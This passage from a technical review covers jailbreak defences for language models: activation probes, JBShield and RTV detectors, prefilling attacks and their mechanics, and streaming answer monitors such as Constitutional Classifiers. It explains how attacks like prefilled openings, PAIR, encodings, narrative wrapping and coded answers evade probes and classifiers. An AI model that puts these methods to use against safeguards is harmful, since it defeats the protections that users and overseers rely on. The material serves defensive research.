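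Kirch and colleagues conclude that different jailbreaks exploit different features of a model, which makes it harder to build a gate that recognises successful jailbreaks in general. But every request in their data was harmful, and the probes only had to separate attacks that worked from attacks that failed. A gate that detects harm has a different task and could still transfer well across jailbreaks.

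### Probes that learn surface patterns

Probes for harm can fail even without a jailbreak. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, trained probes to separate one set of harmful prompts from ordinary instructions. Accuracy was above 98% on new prompts from the same sets, but much lower on AdvBench and HarmBench, two other sets of plainly harmful requests. A probe on Llama 3.1 8B detected 42% of the AdvBench requests and 29% of the HarmBench ones, and some probes on other models detected almost none.

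Wang and colleagues then looked for what the probes had learned to detect instead of harm. A simple classifier that counts words and short phrases was nearly as accurate on the original sets, usually above 95%, so the probes may have reached their accuracy without using the meaning of requests. The researchers next replaced the harmful parts of requests with harmless ones, turning a question about making a bomb into one about making bread. The probe on Llama 3.1 8B still labelled 79% of the altered AdvBench requests as harmful, but only 4% after a language model reworded them.

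The probes had therefore learned how harmful requests in the training data were phrased. They also reacted to individual words, wrongly flagging 40% to 80% of harmless questions such as how to kill a Python process. Reading a different layer or using a neural network made little difference.

The models themselves could distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. When asked whether requests were safe, Llama 3.1 8B classified more than 99% of the harmful ones in both AdvBench and HarmBench as unsafe. This information was available to the probe, but the training data gave it an easier way to separate the two groups. Intent laundering exposes the same weakness in refusal training.

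### AISA: more varied training data

AISA's results suggest that better training data can fix much of this. Song and colleagues trained on about 8,400 prompts. Half were harmful, including nine types of jailbreak, and the rest were harmless, including some chosen to look suspicious. A probe can't do well on this mixture by learning a single style of writing.

All the results below are for Llama 3.1 8B and show the share of harmful requests recognised:

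| Test set | Probe in *False Sense of Security* | AISA | Model asked directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 42% | 99.8% | 99.8% |
| HarmBench | 29% | 98.5% | 99.5% |

The comparison isn't controlled, because AISA also reads different activations. Some of AISA's training attacks may also have started from AdvBench requests. Still, Song and colleagues attribute about half of AISA's success to their dataset, and the other detectors they retrained on it also improved.

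AISA correctly labelled 98.9% of prompts in a mix of harmless instructions and the nine jailbreak types. These include PAIR, AutoDAN, CodeChameleon, ReNeLLM and DeepInception, so one probe can cover role-play, code and machine-written prompts. But all nine types were in the training data, so the result only covers new examples of known attack families. The researchers left out GCG, partly because simple text filters can stop it, and assumed that the attacker doesn't know about the defence.

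AISA's results on other collections are more mixed. Its accuracy was 97% on jailbreaks collected during safety testing of Llama 3, 89% on the machine-written prompts in WildGuardTest, and only 72% on AEGIS 2, a large hand-labelled set. It also struggled to tell forbidden questions from harmless but sensitive ones, with 79% accuracy even though it had trained on similar examples.

### Gemini: long prompts and new disguises

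Kramár and colleagues at Google ran a stronger test of transfer because they trained their Gemini probes on data that contained no jailbreaks. The 3,175 training examples were mostly short attack requests and ordinary prompts, and only 41 were multi-turn attacks. The team then tested the probes on several kinds of input, including prompts of up to about a million tokens.

A probe that averages its scores over all tokens can miss a harmful passage in a very long prompt. Suppose that 50 consecutive harmful tokens score 4 each in a prompt of 100,000 tokens, and the rest score −2. The average is −1.997, almost the same as for a harmless prompt. An attention probe learns to give some tokens more weight, but Kramár and colleagues found that this didn't help enough. The probe they selected computes a weighted average over every stretch of ten tokens and uses the highest average, which would be 4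 in this example.

The table gives the share of attacks each method missed. For the last row, the researchers prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash to act as a guard model.

| Method | Short, plain requests | Multi-turn | Very long prompts | Published jailbreaks | Requests inside narratives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe with averaging | 14% | 63% | 99% | 70% | 48% |
| Attention probe | 10% | 36% | 88% | 2% | 43% |
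| Selected probe | 9% | 26% | 3% | 2% | 42% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 9% | 14% | 6% | 9% | 21% |

All four had false positive rates of about 1% or lower on ordinary short prompts. The linear probe may have done better with different training settings, because the ones used suited larger probes. On other tasks, the same set-up did worse than standard logistic regression.

The selected probe missed only 2% of published jailbreaks although it wasn't trained on any, so probes can transfer to new attacks. These jailbreaks apply a fixed change to a request, such as adding a suffix, and many of them probably leave the request readable. The probe missed 42% of the narrative attacks, in which Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote a separate story around each request. Flash missed half as many, so using it as a second check could help, but only for stories whose probe scores are high enough for them to be sent to it.

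Taking the highest score makes false alarms more likely on long prompts, because any one of thousands of stretches can trigger one. A linear probe that used the maximum of a moving average flagged 14% of long harmless prompts, compared with 1.2% for the selected probe. Training an attention probe on long prompts also worked and cut its misses on long attacks to 1.3%, but it made training 22 times as expensive.

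The probes cover only cyberattack requests and check only the input. Google now uses probes based on this work in Gemini. With that much traffic, even a false positive rate of 0.7% would flag a great many harmless requests, which is a good reason to follow the probe with another check.

### JBShield: two conditions at once

*JBShield* (Zhang, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) tries to separate harm from the jailbreak itself by computing two directions from the activations at the last prompt token. The "toxic" direction v_t comes from differences between harmful and harmless requests, and the "jailbreak" direction v_j comes from differences between jailbreaks and plain harmful requests. Each direction comes from the layer where its two groups differ most.

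For a new prompt with activation h at the relevant layer, JBShield computes two cosine similarities:

- toxic score = cos(h − average for harmless requests, v_t)
- jailbreak score = cos(h − average for harmful requests, v_j)

JBShield flags a prompt only if its toxic score and jailbreak score both exceed their thresholds. A plain harmful request should have a high toxic score but a low jailbreak score, so JBShield leaves it to the model's refusal training. A harmless role-play might have a high jailbreak score but a low toxic score. Requiring both scores to be high reduces false alarms, but JBShield can't detect more attacks than the weaker of the two tests would alone.

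When JBShield detects a jailbreak, it steers the model by adding a multiple of v_t to strengthen the signs of harm and subtracting a multiple of v_j to weaken the jailbreak's effect. Zhang and colleagues report that, across five open models and nine attacks, detection accuracy averaged 95% and steering reduced the average attack success rate from 61% to 2%.

These figures are weak evidence of how well JBShield works on attack types it has no examples of. It needs about 30 examples of each attack type and computes a separate jailbreak direction for each one, but a real service doesn't know in advance which type it will receive. *Revisiting JBShield* (Derya and Sunar, 2026) also shows that an attacker who knows how the defence works can get past it.

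### The rebuilt defence

Derya and Sunar replaced the two tests with a single one, Representation Trajectory Verification (RTV), which needs no examples of jailbreaks. It checks whether a prompt's activations resemble those of either ordinary harmless requests or plain harmful ones:

1. Compute a refusal direction at layers 18, 25 and 32 of Llama 3 8B.
2. For each of the last five prompt tokens, compute the cosine similarity between its activation and the refusal direction at each layer. This gives a list of 15 numbers, f.
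3. From 100 harmless and 100 harmful requests, compute the average list μ for each group and its covariance matrix Σ, which records how the 15 numbers vary together.
4. Measure the distance from f to each group, and flag the prompt if the smaller distance exceeds a threshold.

The distance is the Mahalanobis distance:

d = √( (f − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ) )

With a single number, this distance is how many standard deviations the prompt lies from the average. With 15 numbers, it also accounts for correlations, so a combination of values can be unusual even if each value is normal by itself. Derya and Sunar set the threshold so that about 5% of the harmless and harmful requests used for calibration would exceed it.

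Every attack family is new to RTV, which makes its results useful evidence on transfer. These are the detection accuracies on Llama 3 8B, with 50 prompts per attack:

| Attack | JBShield | RTV |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten prompts | 91% | 96% |
| GCG | 98% | 88% |
| Random search | 100% | 100% |
| AutoDAN | 97% | 72% |
| PAIR | 77% | 58% |
| DrAttack | 97% | 100% |
| Puzzler (indirect clues) | 99% | 100% |
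| Zulu translation | 99% | 100% |
| Base64 encoding | 97% | 100% |

RTV does best on attacks that change the form of a request the most. PAIR's fluent prompts are the hardest for both defences to detect, just as the narratives were the hardest for Gemini's probes. Because the PAIR test used only 50 prompts, the 95% interval for RTV's detection rate is wide, from about 44% to 71%. Even at the top of that range, RTV would miss more than a quarter of PAIR attacks.

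The perfect scores on Zulu and Base64 also need some caution, because RTV flags whatever looks unlike its calibration data and the harmless test prompts were everyday English instructions. A harmless question in Zulu might look just as unusual as a harmful one. At a false positive rate of 5%, RTV would already flag about 500 harmless requests for every harmful one in the base-rate example. A stricter threshold would flag fewer, but it would also miss more attacks. On prompts from the attack that defeated JBShield, lowering the false positive rate to 1% reduced RTV's detection rate from 100% to 81%.

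## Prefilling attacks and what a prompt-time defence can see

Most of the probes described so far read the end of the prompt, but a prefilling attack acts after that point and leaves the request in plain words. In the lemon cake example, the user's turn would contain the ordinary question, and the assistant's turn would already begin "Sure, here is how to bake a lemon cake". Prefilling needs no search and almost no computing power, yet it often works on models that refuse the same request when asked directly.

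### Why a few words are enough

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, argue that safety training mainly changes how a model begins its answers. They gave 330 harmful requests to Llama 2-7B and Gemma 7B. The safety-trained Llama model started with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time. The base versions of both models, which had no safety training, also looked almost safe when the researchers prefilled their answers with "I apologize, but I cannot". Harmful answers fell from 68.6% to 2.1% for Llama and from 85.4% to 1.0% for Gemma.

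To find out where safety training has its effect, Qi and colleagues compared trained and base models at every token of a set of harmful answers. For a request x and an answer y₁, y₂, …, the difference at token k is the KL divergence

D(k) = Σ p(v) log( p(v) / q(v) ), summed over all possible tokens v

where p(v) is the probability the trained model gives to v as the next token after x and y₁ to y₍k−1₎, and q(v) is the base model's probability. D(k) is zero when the two models agree completely. It was high for the first few tokens and much lower afterwards. Once a harmful answer is under way, the trained model continues it much as the base model would.

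The probability of a whole harmful answer has two factors:

p(answer | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(rest of the answer | x, y₁)

Training can make the product of an answer's token probabilities tiny by reducing only the first one, p(y₁ | x). Prefilling supplies the first token, y₁, so its probability no longer matters, and the rest of the answer may still be likely.

Qi and colleagues also explain why safety training has so little effect beyond the start of an answer. People who write example answers don't write ones that begin with harmful instructions and then refuse. When developers train a model on ratings of its own answers, it soon starts nearly all its answers to harmful requests with a refusal, so the later parts of harmful answers rarely get rated.

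This suggests a remedy, which the researchers tried on Llama 2-7B. They trained it further on 256 harmful requests with refusals. Half of the time the refusal came at the start, and otherwise it followed the first 1 to 100 tokens of a harmful answer. They mixed in harmless instructions to preserve the model's usefulness. The table shows attack success rates when they prefilled the opening of a harmful answer:

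| Tokens prefilled | Original model | After recovery training |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| 10 | 51.5% | 2.9% |
| 20 | 56.1% | 3.4% |
| 40 | 57.0% | 4.5% |

Recovery training also reduced GCG's success rate on AdvBench from 65.6% to 19.0%, as expected if GCG works by getting the model to start by agreeing. The model's score in a general comparison of answer quality fell only slightly, from 51.8% to 49.5%. However, the prefilling test may overstate how well the method works, because its attacks, like the training examples, used harmful answers cut off partway.

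*ShallowDefend* (October 2026) still described the safety training of current models as shallow. Its method keeps the safety decision early, but has the model begin its answer with an explicit assessment whose verdict controls the rest. Training changes the model's predictions throughout the assessment, most of all near the verdict. An attacker who can prefill the assistant's turn might also be able to write the assessment, so the method probably works best where users can't prefill that turn.

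### Simple prefills on newer models

In *Sockpuppetting*, Dotsinski and Eustratiadis (2026) tested how much the wording of a prefill matters by trying three slightly different openings that agreed to the request on 100 AdvBench requests. They counted the attack on a request as successful if any of the three worked. The success rates were 22% on Gemma 7B, 90% on Llama 3.1 8B and 99% on Qwen3 8B. Qwen3 was the least likely of the three models to answer harmful requests without an attack, so a high refusal rate on plain requests is weak evidence of resistance to prefilling.

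The standard opening alone succeeded on only 61% of requests to Qwen3. A defence tested only against that opening could look much stronger than it is, so Dotsinski and Eustratiadis recommend testing against several openings. Gemma did better partly because it often began to agree and then broke off to refuse, which is the behaviour that recovery training teaches.

The researchers use "sockpuppetting" for a different attack, in which a gradient search chooses the text placed in the assistant's turn. They developed one such text per model on 25 requests and tested it on 100 others. On Llama 3.1 8B, it beat a comparable GCG suffix in the user's turn by 64 percentage points, but the two searches had aimed for different opening phrases. When both used the same phrase, the gap almost disappeared on Llama and Gemma and remained clear only on Qwen3. On Llama and Qwen3, the gradient search also did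 worse than the best simple prefill despite needing more computation, so simple prefills are the more pressing threat.

### A model that represents the harm and answers anyway

A model might answer a prefilled request because it failed to recognise the harm, or despite recognising it. Kwon (2026), in *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, examined this with a linear probe on the last token before the assistant's answer. Kwon trained the probe on plain harmful and harmless requests, then prefilled the words "Sure, here is" on four small models:

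| Model | Harmful requests refused, without and with the prefill | Average probe score, harmful requests answered | Average probe score, harmless requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 100%, 3% | 0.975 | 0.055 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 98%, 5% | 0.981 | 0.048 |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 63%, 0% | 0.958 | 0.044 |
| Phi-3-mini-3.8B | 100%, 0% | 0.907 | 0.122 |

The prefill can't change these scores under causal attention, so Kwon doesn't count their stability as a discovery. The experiment does show that these models already had a strong internal signal of harm for the requests they went on to answer. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, answered requests scored as high as refused ones.

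The attack also worked on larger models, though less completely. Refusals fell from 98% to 24% on Qwen2.5-7B and from 100% to 15% on Phi-3-medium, which has 14 billion parameters and heavy safety training. Kwon counted refusals with a keyword judge. In a check of 50 answers from Qwen2.5-1.5B, 45 of the 48 that didn't refuse contained harmful content, so the keyword count was reasonable here.

The harm signal has some influence on refusal. With a weaker prefill, the model refused 41 of 70 harmful requests and answered the other 29. When a refused request was paired with an answered one, the refused request had the higher harm score in 63% to 72% of pairs, depending on the layer, where chance would give 50%. A full-strength prefill seems to outweigh the signal.

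#### The first eleven tokens

Kwon then looked for the positions where the prefill has its effect. The experiment used a 22-token window on Qwen2.5-1.5B, made up of the four prefilled tokens and the first 18 new ones. Kwon added the probe's harm direction to the activations in different parts of the window and counted how many of 100 harmful requests the model refused.

| Where Kwon added the harm direction | Refusals |
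|---|---|
| Nowhere | 3% |
| Whole window | 41% |
| First half | 42% |
| Second half, at double strength | 6% |
| Onset of the answer only | 9% |

The "first half" in the paper's title is therefore the first half of this short window, about eleven tokens, not half of a full answer. It includes the prefill. Adding the direction only to new tokens restored refusal in at most 3% of cases, and adding it only to the user's prompt had no effect.

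Some of the recovery came from disturbing the model at all. In a related test, the harm direction restored refusal on 48% of requests, while random vectors of the same size restored it on 14% on average. Replacing the whole activation at the start of the answer with an average from harmful requests restored refusal every time, but so did an average from harmless requests, so interrupting the continuation was enough regardless of what the replacement represented.

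Kwon computed the average difference between the model's activations when it refused and when it complied, then added this difference to the activations in the early part of the answer. This fuller correction worked better than the harm direction. Refusals rose to 74% on requests not used to compute the difference, compared with 0% when a random vector was added instead. Refusals of harmless requests rose only from 12% to 18%.

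In another experiment, Kwon blocked attention from the first generated tokens to the prefilled ones. Harmful content fell from 51% to 18%, and refusals rose from 3% to 24%. Removing the same amount of attention to other parts of the prompt changed neither figure by more than two points. The intervention also lowered harmful content in the base model, from 64% to 25%, even though that model had no safety training for prefilling to disable. Prefilling therefore seems to rely mostly on a language model's ordinary tendency to continue a text. This fits Qi and colleagues' finding that safety-trained and base models behave alike after the first few tokens.

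Kwon ran the full set of causal tests on only two models, both under 4 billion parameters. The base-model result also held at 7 billion parameters, but the return of refusals did not clearly replicate in the safety-trained model of that size.

### Where the defence takes its reading

Suppose that the cake request and its chat markers take up tokens 1 to 20, the last of which opens the assistant's turn. The attacker prefills tokens 21 to 24, and the model writes its first new token at position 25. Defences could take several readings before that token appears:

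| Reading | Tokens used | Can the prefill change it? |
|---|---|---|
| End of the user's turn | 20 | No |
| Average over all tokens so far | 1 to 24 | Yes, slightly |
| Last five tokens so far | 20 to 24 | Yes, mostly |
| Last token so far | 24 | Yes |

No prefill can change the activation at position 20. The activation at position 24 depends on both the request and the prefill, and may look quite different from that of a plain harmful request. All four readings are taken before the model writes anything, so a prompt-time defence could use any of them, and whether it can detect prefilling depends on which it uses.

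Software often treats everything before the first new token as the prompt, including any prefilled text. Code that reads "the last prompt token" would then use position 20 for an ordinary request and position 24 for one with a four-token prefill. RTV reads the last five prompt tokens, so four of them would come from the attacker's prefill. A developer can avoid this by counting back from the end of the user's turn.

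Text filters have the same advantage if they check the user's message by itself. Dotsinski and Eustratiadis say that conventional input and output filters offer limited protection against prefilling. That is true when people run their own copy of a model, because they can remove the filters. It is less convincing for a hosted service, where the harmful request still reaches the input filter in plain words.

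A prefill can't change a probe's reading of the prompt, but that reading may still be wrong. Kwon's probe flagged all the attacked requests and none of the ordinary instructions, but this only reflects how well it classifies AdvBench requests without an attack. Its average score was 0.97 for harmful AdvBench requests but 0.49 for unsafe XSTest requests, which are worded differently. Adding a second source of harmful requests to the training data raised the XSTest score to 0.89, but also raised the false positive rate on harmless questions that sound dangerous from 12% to 64%.

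Attackers can also combine prefilling with a reworded or encoded request, which does change the reading at position 20. If the harmful goal appears only in the prefilled text, the user's turn contains nothing for the defence to detect. The defence protects against attacks that leave a recognisable request in the prompt and change only what follows.

After detecting a harmful request, a defence can block it so that the prefill is never used, or steer the model to overcome the prefill, which is harder to do without side effects. When Kwon added the harm direction at every position, including the prompt, the model refused 58% of prefilled harmful requests but also 40% of prefilled harmless ones. Adding it only in the answer lowered these rates to 48% and 12%.

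### Mitra's comparison and its withdrawn results

The most direct comparison of activation defences against prefilling has no usable results. In *Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot*, Mitra (2026) set out to test five conditions: no defence, fixed steering, CAST, AlphaSteer, and steering triggered by a prompt probe. The study covered five attacks (GCG, AutoDAN, DeepInception, prefilling and intent laundering) on seven models with 7 to 31 billion parameters. Its main claims were that prompt-time activation defences miss prefilling and that a probe on the first few generated tokens catches it.

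In a notice added to the first page in November 2026, Mitra says that errors in the evaluation code leave the empirical results unsupported, and names both of these claims. The code repository has a list of known issues. The rest of the paper is unchanged, so the abstract and tables still contain the old figures, and anyone who finds them quoted elsewhere should disregard them. The notice does not show that the claims are false, so the study leaves open whether CAST or AlphaSteer stops prefilling.

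#### The surviving corollary

According to the notice, one theoretical argument does not depend on the experiments. It concerns defences that compare an activation with a reference built from harmless requests, such as a range of directions or a null space. Mitra calls them "structurally blind to attacks that craft activations to lie inside that reference". Let a(h, R) measure how well an activation h agrees with the reference R, and suppose that the defence acts only if

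a(h, R) < τ

Then any attack with a(h, R) ≥ τ gets through untouched.

This is correct, but it follows directly from the definition of the gate, just as a perplexity filter misses every attack whose perplexity is below its threshold. The result is informative about a real defence only if we know whether an attacker can place the activation inside the reference and still get a harmful answer. For prefilling, the paper's proof sketch takes this step from an earlier proposition, which rests on measurements of how prefills move activations in Llama and Mistral models. The application to prefilling therefore depends on those experiments, even if the general statement does not.

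Causal attention limits that application further, because a prefill cannot change the activations at earlier tokens. If the activation at the end of the user's turn lies outside R for a plain harmful request, it stays outside after any prefill. Mitra describes prefilling as moving the activation at the final prompt token, which is possible only if that token comes after the prefill. The argument could therefore apply to a gate that reads position 24 in the cake example, but it gives no reason to think that prefilling defeats a gate at position 20.

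#### A correction that points the wrong way

The proof sketch also covers a second kind of failure. A defence might react to an activation but push it in an unhelpful direction, and Mitra counts this as the gate deciding not to intervene. That doesn't follow, because the defence has intervened. AlphaSteer, whose correction is λΔPh, makes the difference clear. In the earlier example with two numbers, that correction kept only the second number of the activation. With λ = 1, these are the results for three activations:

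| Activation | Correction | Result |
|---|---|---|
| (3, 2), plain harmful request | (0, 2) | (3, 4), closer to refusal |
| (3, 0), inside the harmless reference | (0, 0) | (3, 0), unchanged |
| (3, −2), outside the reference on the other side | (0, −2) | (3, −4), further from refusal |

An attack that produced (3, 0) would fit the corollary, but one that produced (3, −2) would not, because its activation is as far from the harmless reference as a plain harmful request's. For the second attack, AlphaSteer would make a large correction that weakens refusal further, because the correction is a linear function of the activation and reversing the sign of Ph reverses its direction. It is unknown whether real prefills have this effect.

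The two failures need different remedies. If an activation lies inside the reference, this gate has no warning sign to detect, so the system needs another source of information. The distance of an activation outside the reference would be enough warning on its own, and the system could block the request instead of steering.

#### The same limit for probes on the answer

The corollary also applies to the probe on the first new tokens that Mitra presents as the solution. A linear probe flags an activation when w · h + b exceeds some value, so its harmless region is everything on the other side of that boundary, and an attack that keeps the activations there goes undetected. Mitra includes a linear probe on the prompt among the defences that the corollary covers, and the same reasoning holds when the probe reads a later token. It also holds when the probe reads several layers at once, since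 their activations can be joined into one longer vector with its own harmless region.

A prompt can hide its purpose, but a useful harmful answer eventually has to contain the harmful content, so a probe that reads activations later has more information. However, the prefill can influence every activation that comes after it. A probe at the end of the user's turn avoids that influence but has no information about the answer. Probing at both positions therefore makes sense, and this argument doesn't depend on the corollary.

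### Interfaces that reject prefills

A company that hosts a model can refuse to accept a partly written answer, as Anthropic does with its newer models. *Run Claude 4.6+ reliably across Anthropic, Bedrock, Vertex AI, and LiteLLM* (2026), a notice from the software company Agno, dates the change to Claude 4.6 and says it applies whichever cloud service provides the model. cormierjohn, a user of another cloud service, Databricks, reported the same rejection with Claude Opus 4.7 in *FMAPI Anthropic endpoint rejects requests with trailing assistant message*. Older models such as Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic plans to retire in January 2027, predate the restriction.

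Anthropic's API reference page *Create a Message* describes one narrow exception for Claude models that normally reject prefills. If another model refuses partway through an answer, a developer can ask one of these models to continue the text written so far. The developer has to send back a code that the API issued with the refusal. By default, the request fails unless it matches the original request and any added text is what the first model wrote, so an attacker can't use the exception to insert their own opening.

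Rejecting prefills doesn't stop people from inventing earlier parts of a conversation. A developer normally sends the whole history with each request and could change the model's previous answers before adding a new user message. Agno's software, for harmless reasons, adds a short user message when a conversation ends with an assistant turn, so that the model will accept the request. The model then starts a new answer, which gives its refusal training another chance to work, but the supplied text remains in the history.

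According to Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, the interface now checks whether the messages before a block of the model's reasoning are the ones that produced it. The check applies to all accounts using Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, and to newer accounts on several other models. It is meant to stop people from extracting the model's reasoning to train competing systems. It is a poor safeguard against jailbreaks that rely on invented answers, because developers can choose to have the reasoning removed instead of getting an error, and the request then goes through with the edited history.

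Other services still accept prefills. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (Wang, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) found 22 models that accepted them on OpenRouter, which offers access to models from many companies.

### Whether a model can notice the insertion

If the interface allows prefilling, a system prompt could warn the model that someone else may have written part of its answer. Wang and colleagues provide indirect evidence on how well such a warning might work. They asked models to choose between harmless options, such as independent and big-budget video games, and kept only the questions that a model answered the same way across seven rewordings. They then inserted text arguing for the other option into the model's reasoning, the start of its answer or an earlier turn.

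The researchers separately measured detection, where the model says when asked that someone inserted the text, and resistance, where it abandons the inserted opinion and returns to its usual choice. Claude Opus 4.5 detected 9% to 35% of the insertions, depending on where they were, and never said that its own text was inserted. When the insertion was in its reasoning, it resisted 48.6% of the time. Stronger prompting raised detection of these insertions to 95%, so explaining what to look for can help a great deal.

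Detecting the inserted text had little relation to resisting it, with a correlation of only 0.08 across all models and settings. Wang and colleagues came closest to a prefilling jailbreak when they inserted the start of the answer. In 28% of those cases, Opus 4.5 followed the inserted opinion and later identified it as foreign. They asked about the insertion only after the model had continued from it, and in a jailbreak the model would already have written the harmful answer by then.

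Models may resist harmful prefills more often than prefilled opinions about games, because safety training gives them a strong preference against harmful answers. In further tests, a mismatch in writing style mainly affected whether models detected a prefill, while a conflict with their own preferences mainly affected whether they resisted it. The study did not test whether a warning lowers the success rate of prefilling jailbreaks, so a warning is at most an easy addition to the other defences.

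### Models with public weights

Someone who runs their own copy of a model can ignore all of these restrictions and can also delete the system prompt, the probe or the steering code. A company that hosts an open model can still reject prefills from its customers, but it can't control copies run elsewhere.

Any protection that remains in such copies has to come from the weights. Recovery training can provide it, and Dotsinski and Eustratiadis mention that latent adversarial training and circuit breakers also make simple prefilling attacks less effective. They know of no test of these methods against several prefills per request or against prefills chosen by a gradient search. Someone who has the weights can also remove the protection by further training. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned the original Llama 2 chat model on 100 harmful examples, and its rate of harmful answers rose from 1.5% to 87.9%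 after six update steps. Their recovery-trained version held up better in several cases but remained vulnerable to fine-tuning attacks.

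## Monitoring the answer while it is written

An attacker can disguise a request or prefill the start of an answer, but the attack succeeds only if the model then writes something harmful. A monitor that checks the answer as the model writes it can therefore catch attacks that a defence applied to the prompt misses, without the delay of a filter on completed answers. The monitor scores the text at every token or at some tokens, and when the scores meet a set condition, the system stops the answer and shows a refusal instead.

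The monitor can be a separate language model that reads the text (a streaming classifier) or a probe on the main model's activations. Probes need far less computation. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) estimate that a linear probe on every layer of a model with 27 billion parameters takes about 377,000 calculations per token. A separate model with 4 billion parameters, which is small for a classifier, takes about 8 billion.

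### Turning token scores into a halt

A single token is weak evidence. An answer about storing cleaning products may name a toxic gas, and a monitor may give that token a high score although the rest is harmless. Here are invented scores for two short answers, on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Token | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless answer | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
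| Harmful answer | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

The next table applies four rules, all with a threshold of 0.5. The running average starts at the first score and then changes with each new score s:

new average = 0.4 × s + 0.6 × old average

| Rule for halting | Harmless answer | Harmful answer |
|---|---|---|
| Any score above 0.5 (maximum) | Halts at token 3 | Halts at token 3 |
| Two scores in a row above 0.5 | Continues | Halts at token 4 |
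| Mean of the last three scores above 0.5 | Continues, peak 0.37 | Halts at token 5 |
| Running average above 0.5 | Continues, peak 0.42 | Halts at token 5 |

Only the maximum rule mistakenly halts the harmless answer, but the other rules let through one or two more tokens of the harmful answer.

Averaging protects less well against a single extreme score when scores have no upper limit, as with a probe's raw output before σ turns it into a probability. If 15 tokens score −2 each, a sixteenth token with a score above 30 lifts the mean above zero. By contrast, one token cannot trigger a rule that needs two flags in a row, however extreme its score.

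A long answer, like a long prompt, gives a monitor more chances to raise a false alarm, and the system can't undo a halt. If each token had an independent 0.01% chance of a false alarm, the maximum rule would halt 9.5% of harmless 1,000-token answers. The real figure would be lower because the scores of neighbouring tokens tend to rise and fall together, but a threshold that works for a single check can still be much too low for a thousand.

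### Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic's first published system of this kind has one classifier for prompts and another for answers. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, start from a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden content in plain language. For chemical weapons, the list permits explaining high-school chemistry and forbids purifying restricted chemicals. A language model without safety training writes requests and answers for each entry. The researchers then translate and reword these examples, and put some of them inside known jailbreaks, to vary the classifiers' training data.

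At every token, the answer classifier predicts whether the complete answer will be harmful. If z₁ to z_t are its raw scores so far, the prediction during training is

p_t = (1 − ω) σ(z_t) + ω max( σ(z₁), …, σ(z_t) )

where ω rises gradually from 0 to 1. The maximum matches how the system works in use, since one high score ends the answer for good. Training doesn't start with it because the maximum lets the classifier learn from only one token at a time, which can make training unstable.

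The prompt classifier also blocks requests that set up a code for the answer, because the answer classifier would receive only the coded text.

Sharma and colleagues paid outsiders to attack an early version. About 183 active participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours trying to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They tried role-play, encoding, gradual escalation, splitting a task into innocent-looking parts, and prompts written with the help of other models. None of their 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model gives, though nine reached that level on more than six questions. The participants who wrote the best reports mostly exploited the grading, by rewording questions until they seemed harmless or by getting very long answers that happened to cover more of the marking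 scheme.

This version refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which made it impractical to use. A later version, based on the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku, raised refusals by only 0.38 percentage points in 5,000 real conversations and used 23.7% more compute. On a fixed set of attacks about chemical weapons, it cut the success rate from 86% to less than 5%. Some of those attacks used methods that were not in the training data, but the outside testers never tried to break the later version.

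Sharma and colleagues also reran a sample of the testers' prompts with parts of a system switched off. The attack success rate was 14% with safety training alone, 2% with a prompt classifier added, and 0.5% when a second classifier also monitored the answer. The prompt classifier therefore stopped most of the attacks that got past safety training, and monitoring the answer stopped about three quarters of the rest.

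### Judging the prompt and answer together

Further testing exposed two weaknesses in this design. Attackers could scatter pieces of a request through harmless material, such as a codebase, and have the model put them together. They could also have the model answer in coded language, such as innocent names for chemicals, so that the answer made sense only to someone who had read the prompt. Both disguises make the model less capable. When Cunningham and colleagues applied two such attacks to GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one and 49% with the other. The gap between the two suggests that someone could find a disguise that lowers accuracy less than either of these.

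The 2026 system replaces the separate classifiers with an exchange classifier, which judges each part of the answer together with the prompt. This makes a code much harder to hide, because the classifier receives the prompt that explains the code along with the encoded answer.

An exchange classifier is expensive to run on all traffic, so a linear probe on the main model's activations goes first. It escalates about 5.5% of traffic to a classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5, and the final score combines the two:

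z = 0.55 × z_probe + 0.45 × z_classifier

The probe has to cope with a mismatch in its training data, where each label covers a whole exchange but the probe must give a score at every token. A harmful answer and a harmless one may begin with the same sentence. If every token counted equally, training would push the probe towards a 50% probability of harm throughout that sentence. Cunningham and colleagues instead average the raw scores over 16 tokens and weight the loss at each position by

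w_t = exp(z̄_t) / Σ exp(z̄_s), summed over all positions s

where z̄_t is the average at position t. With averages of −3, −3 and 2, the third position gets almost 99% of the weight. The probe can therefore give a harmless opening a low score without penalty, while a confident false alarm anywhere in a harmless answer costs it a lot. In use, a running average replaces the 16-token mean, because the system then has to store only one number.

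Paid testers attacked four versions of the system, trying to get answers to eight weapons questions. An attack counted as a high-risk vulnerability if, on more than five of the questions, it got answers with at least half the detail an unprotected model gives.

| System | Relative computing cost | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attempts | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
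| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The second system clearly uses less compute. Whether it is more secure is less certain, because testers found so few vulnerabilities and the two systems guarded different models. If the second system were only as secure as the first, testers would find about 3.7 vulnerabilities in 198,000 attempts on average, and they would find one or none by chance about 12% of the time.

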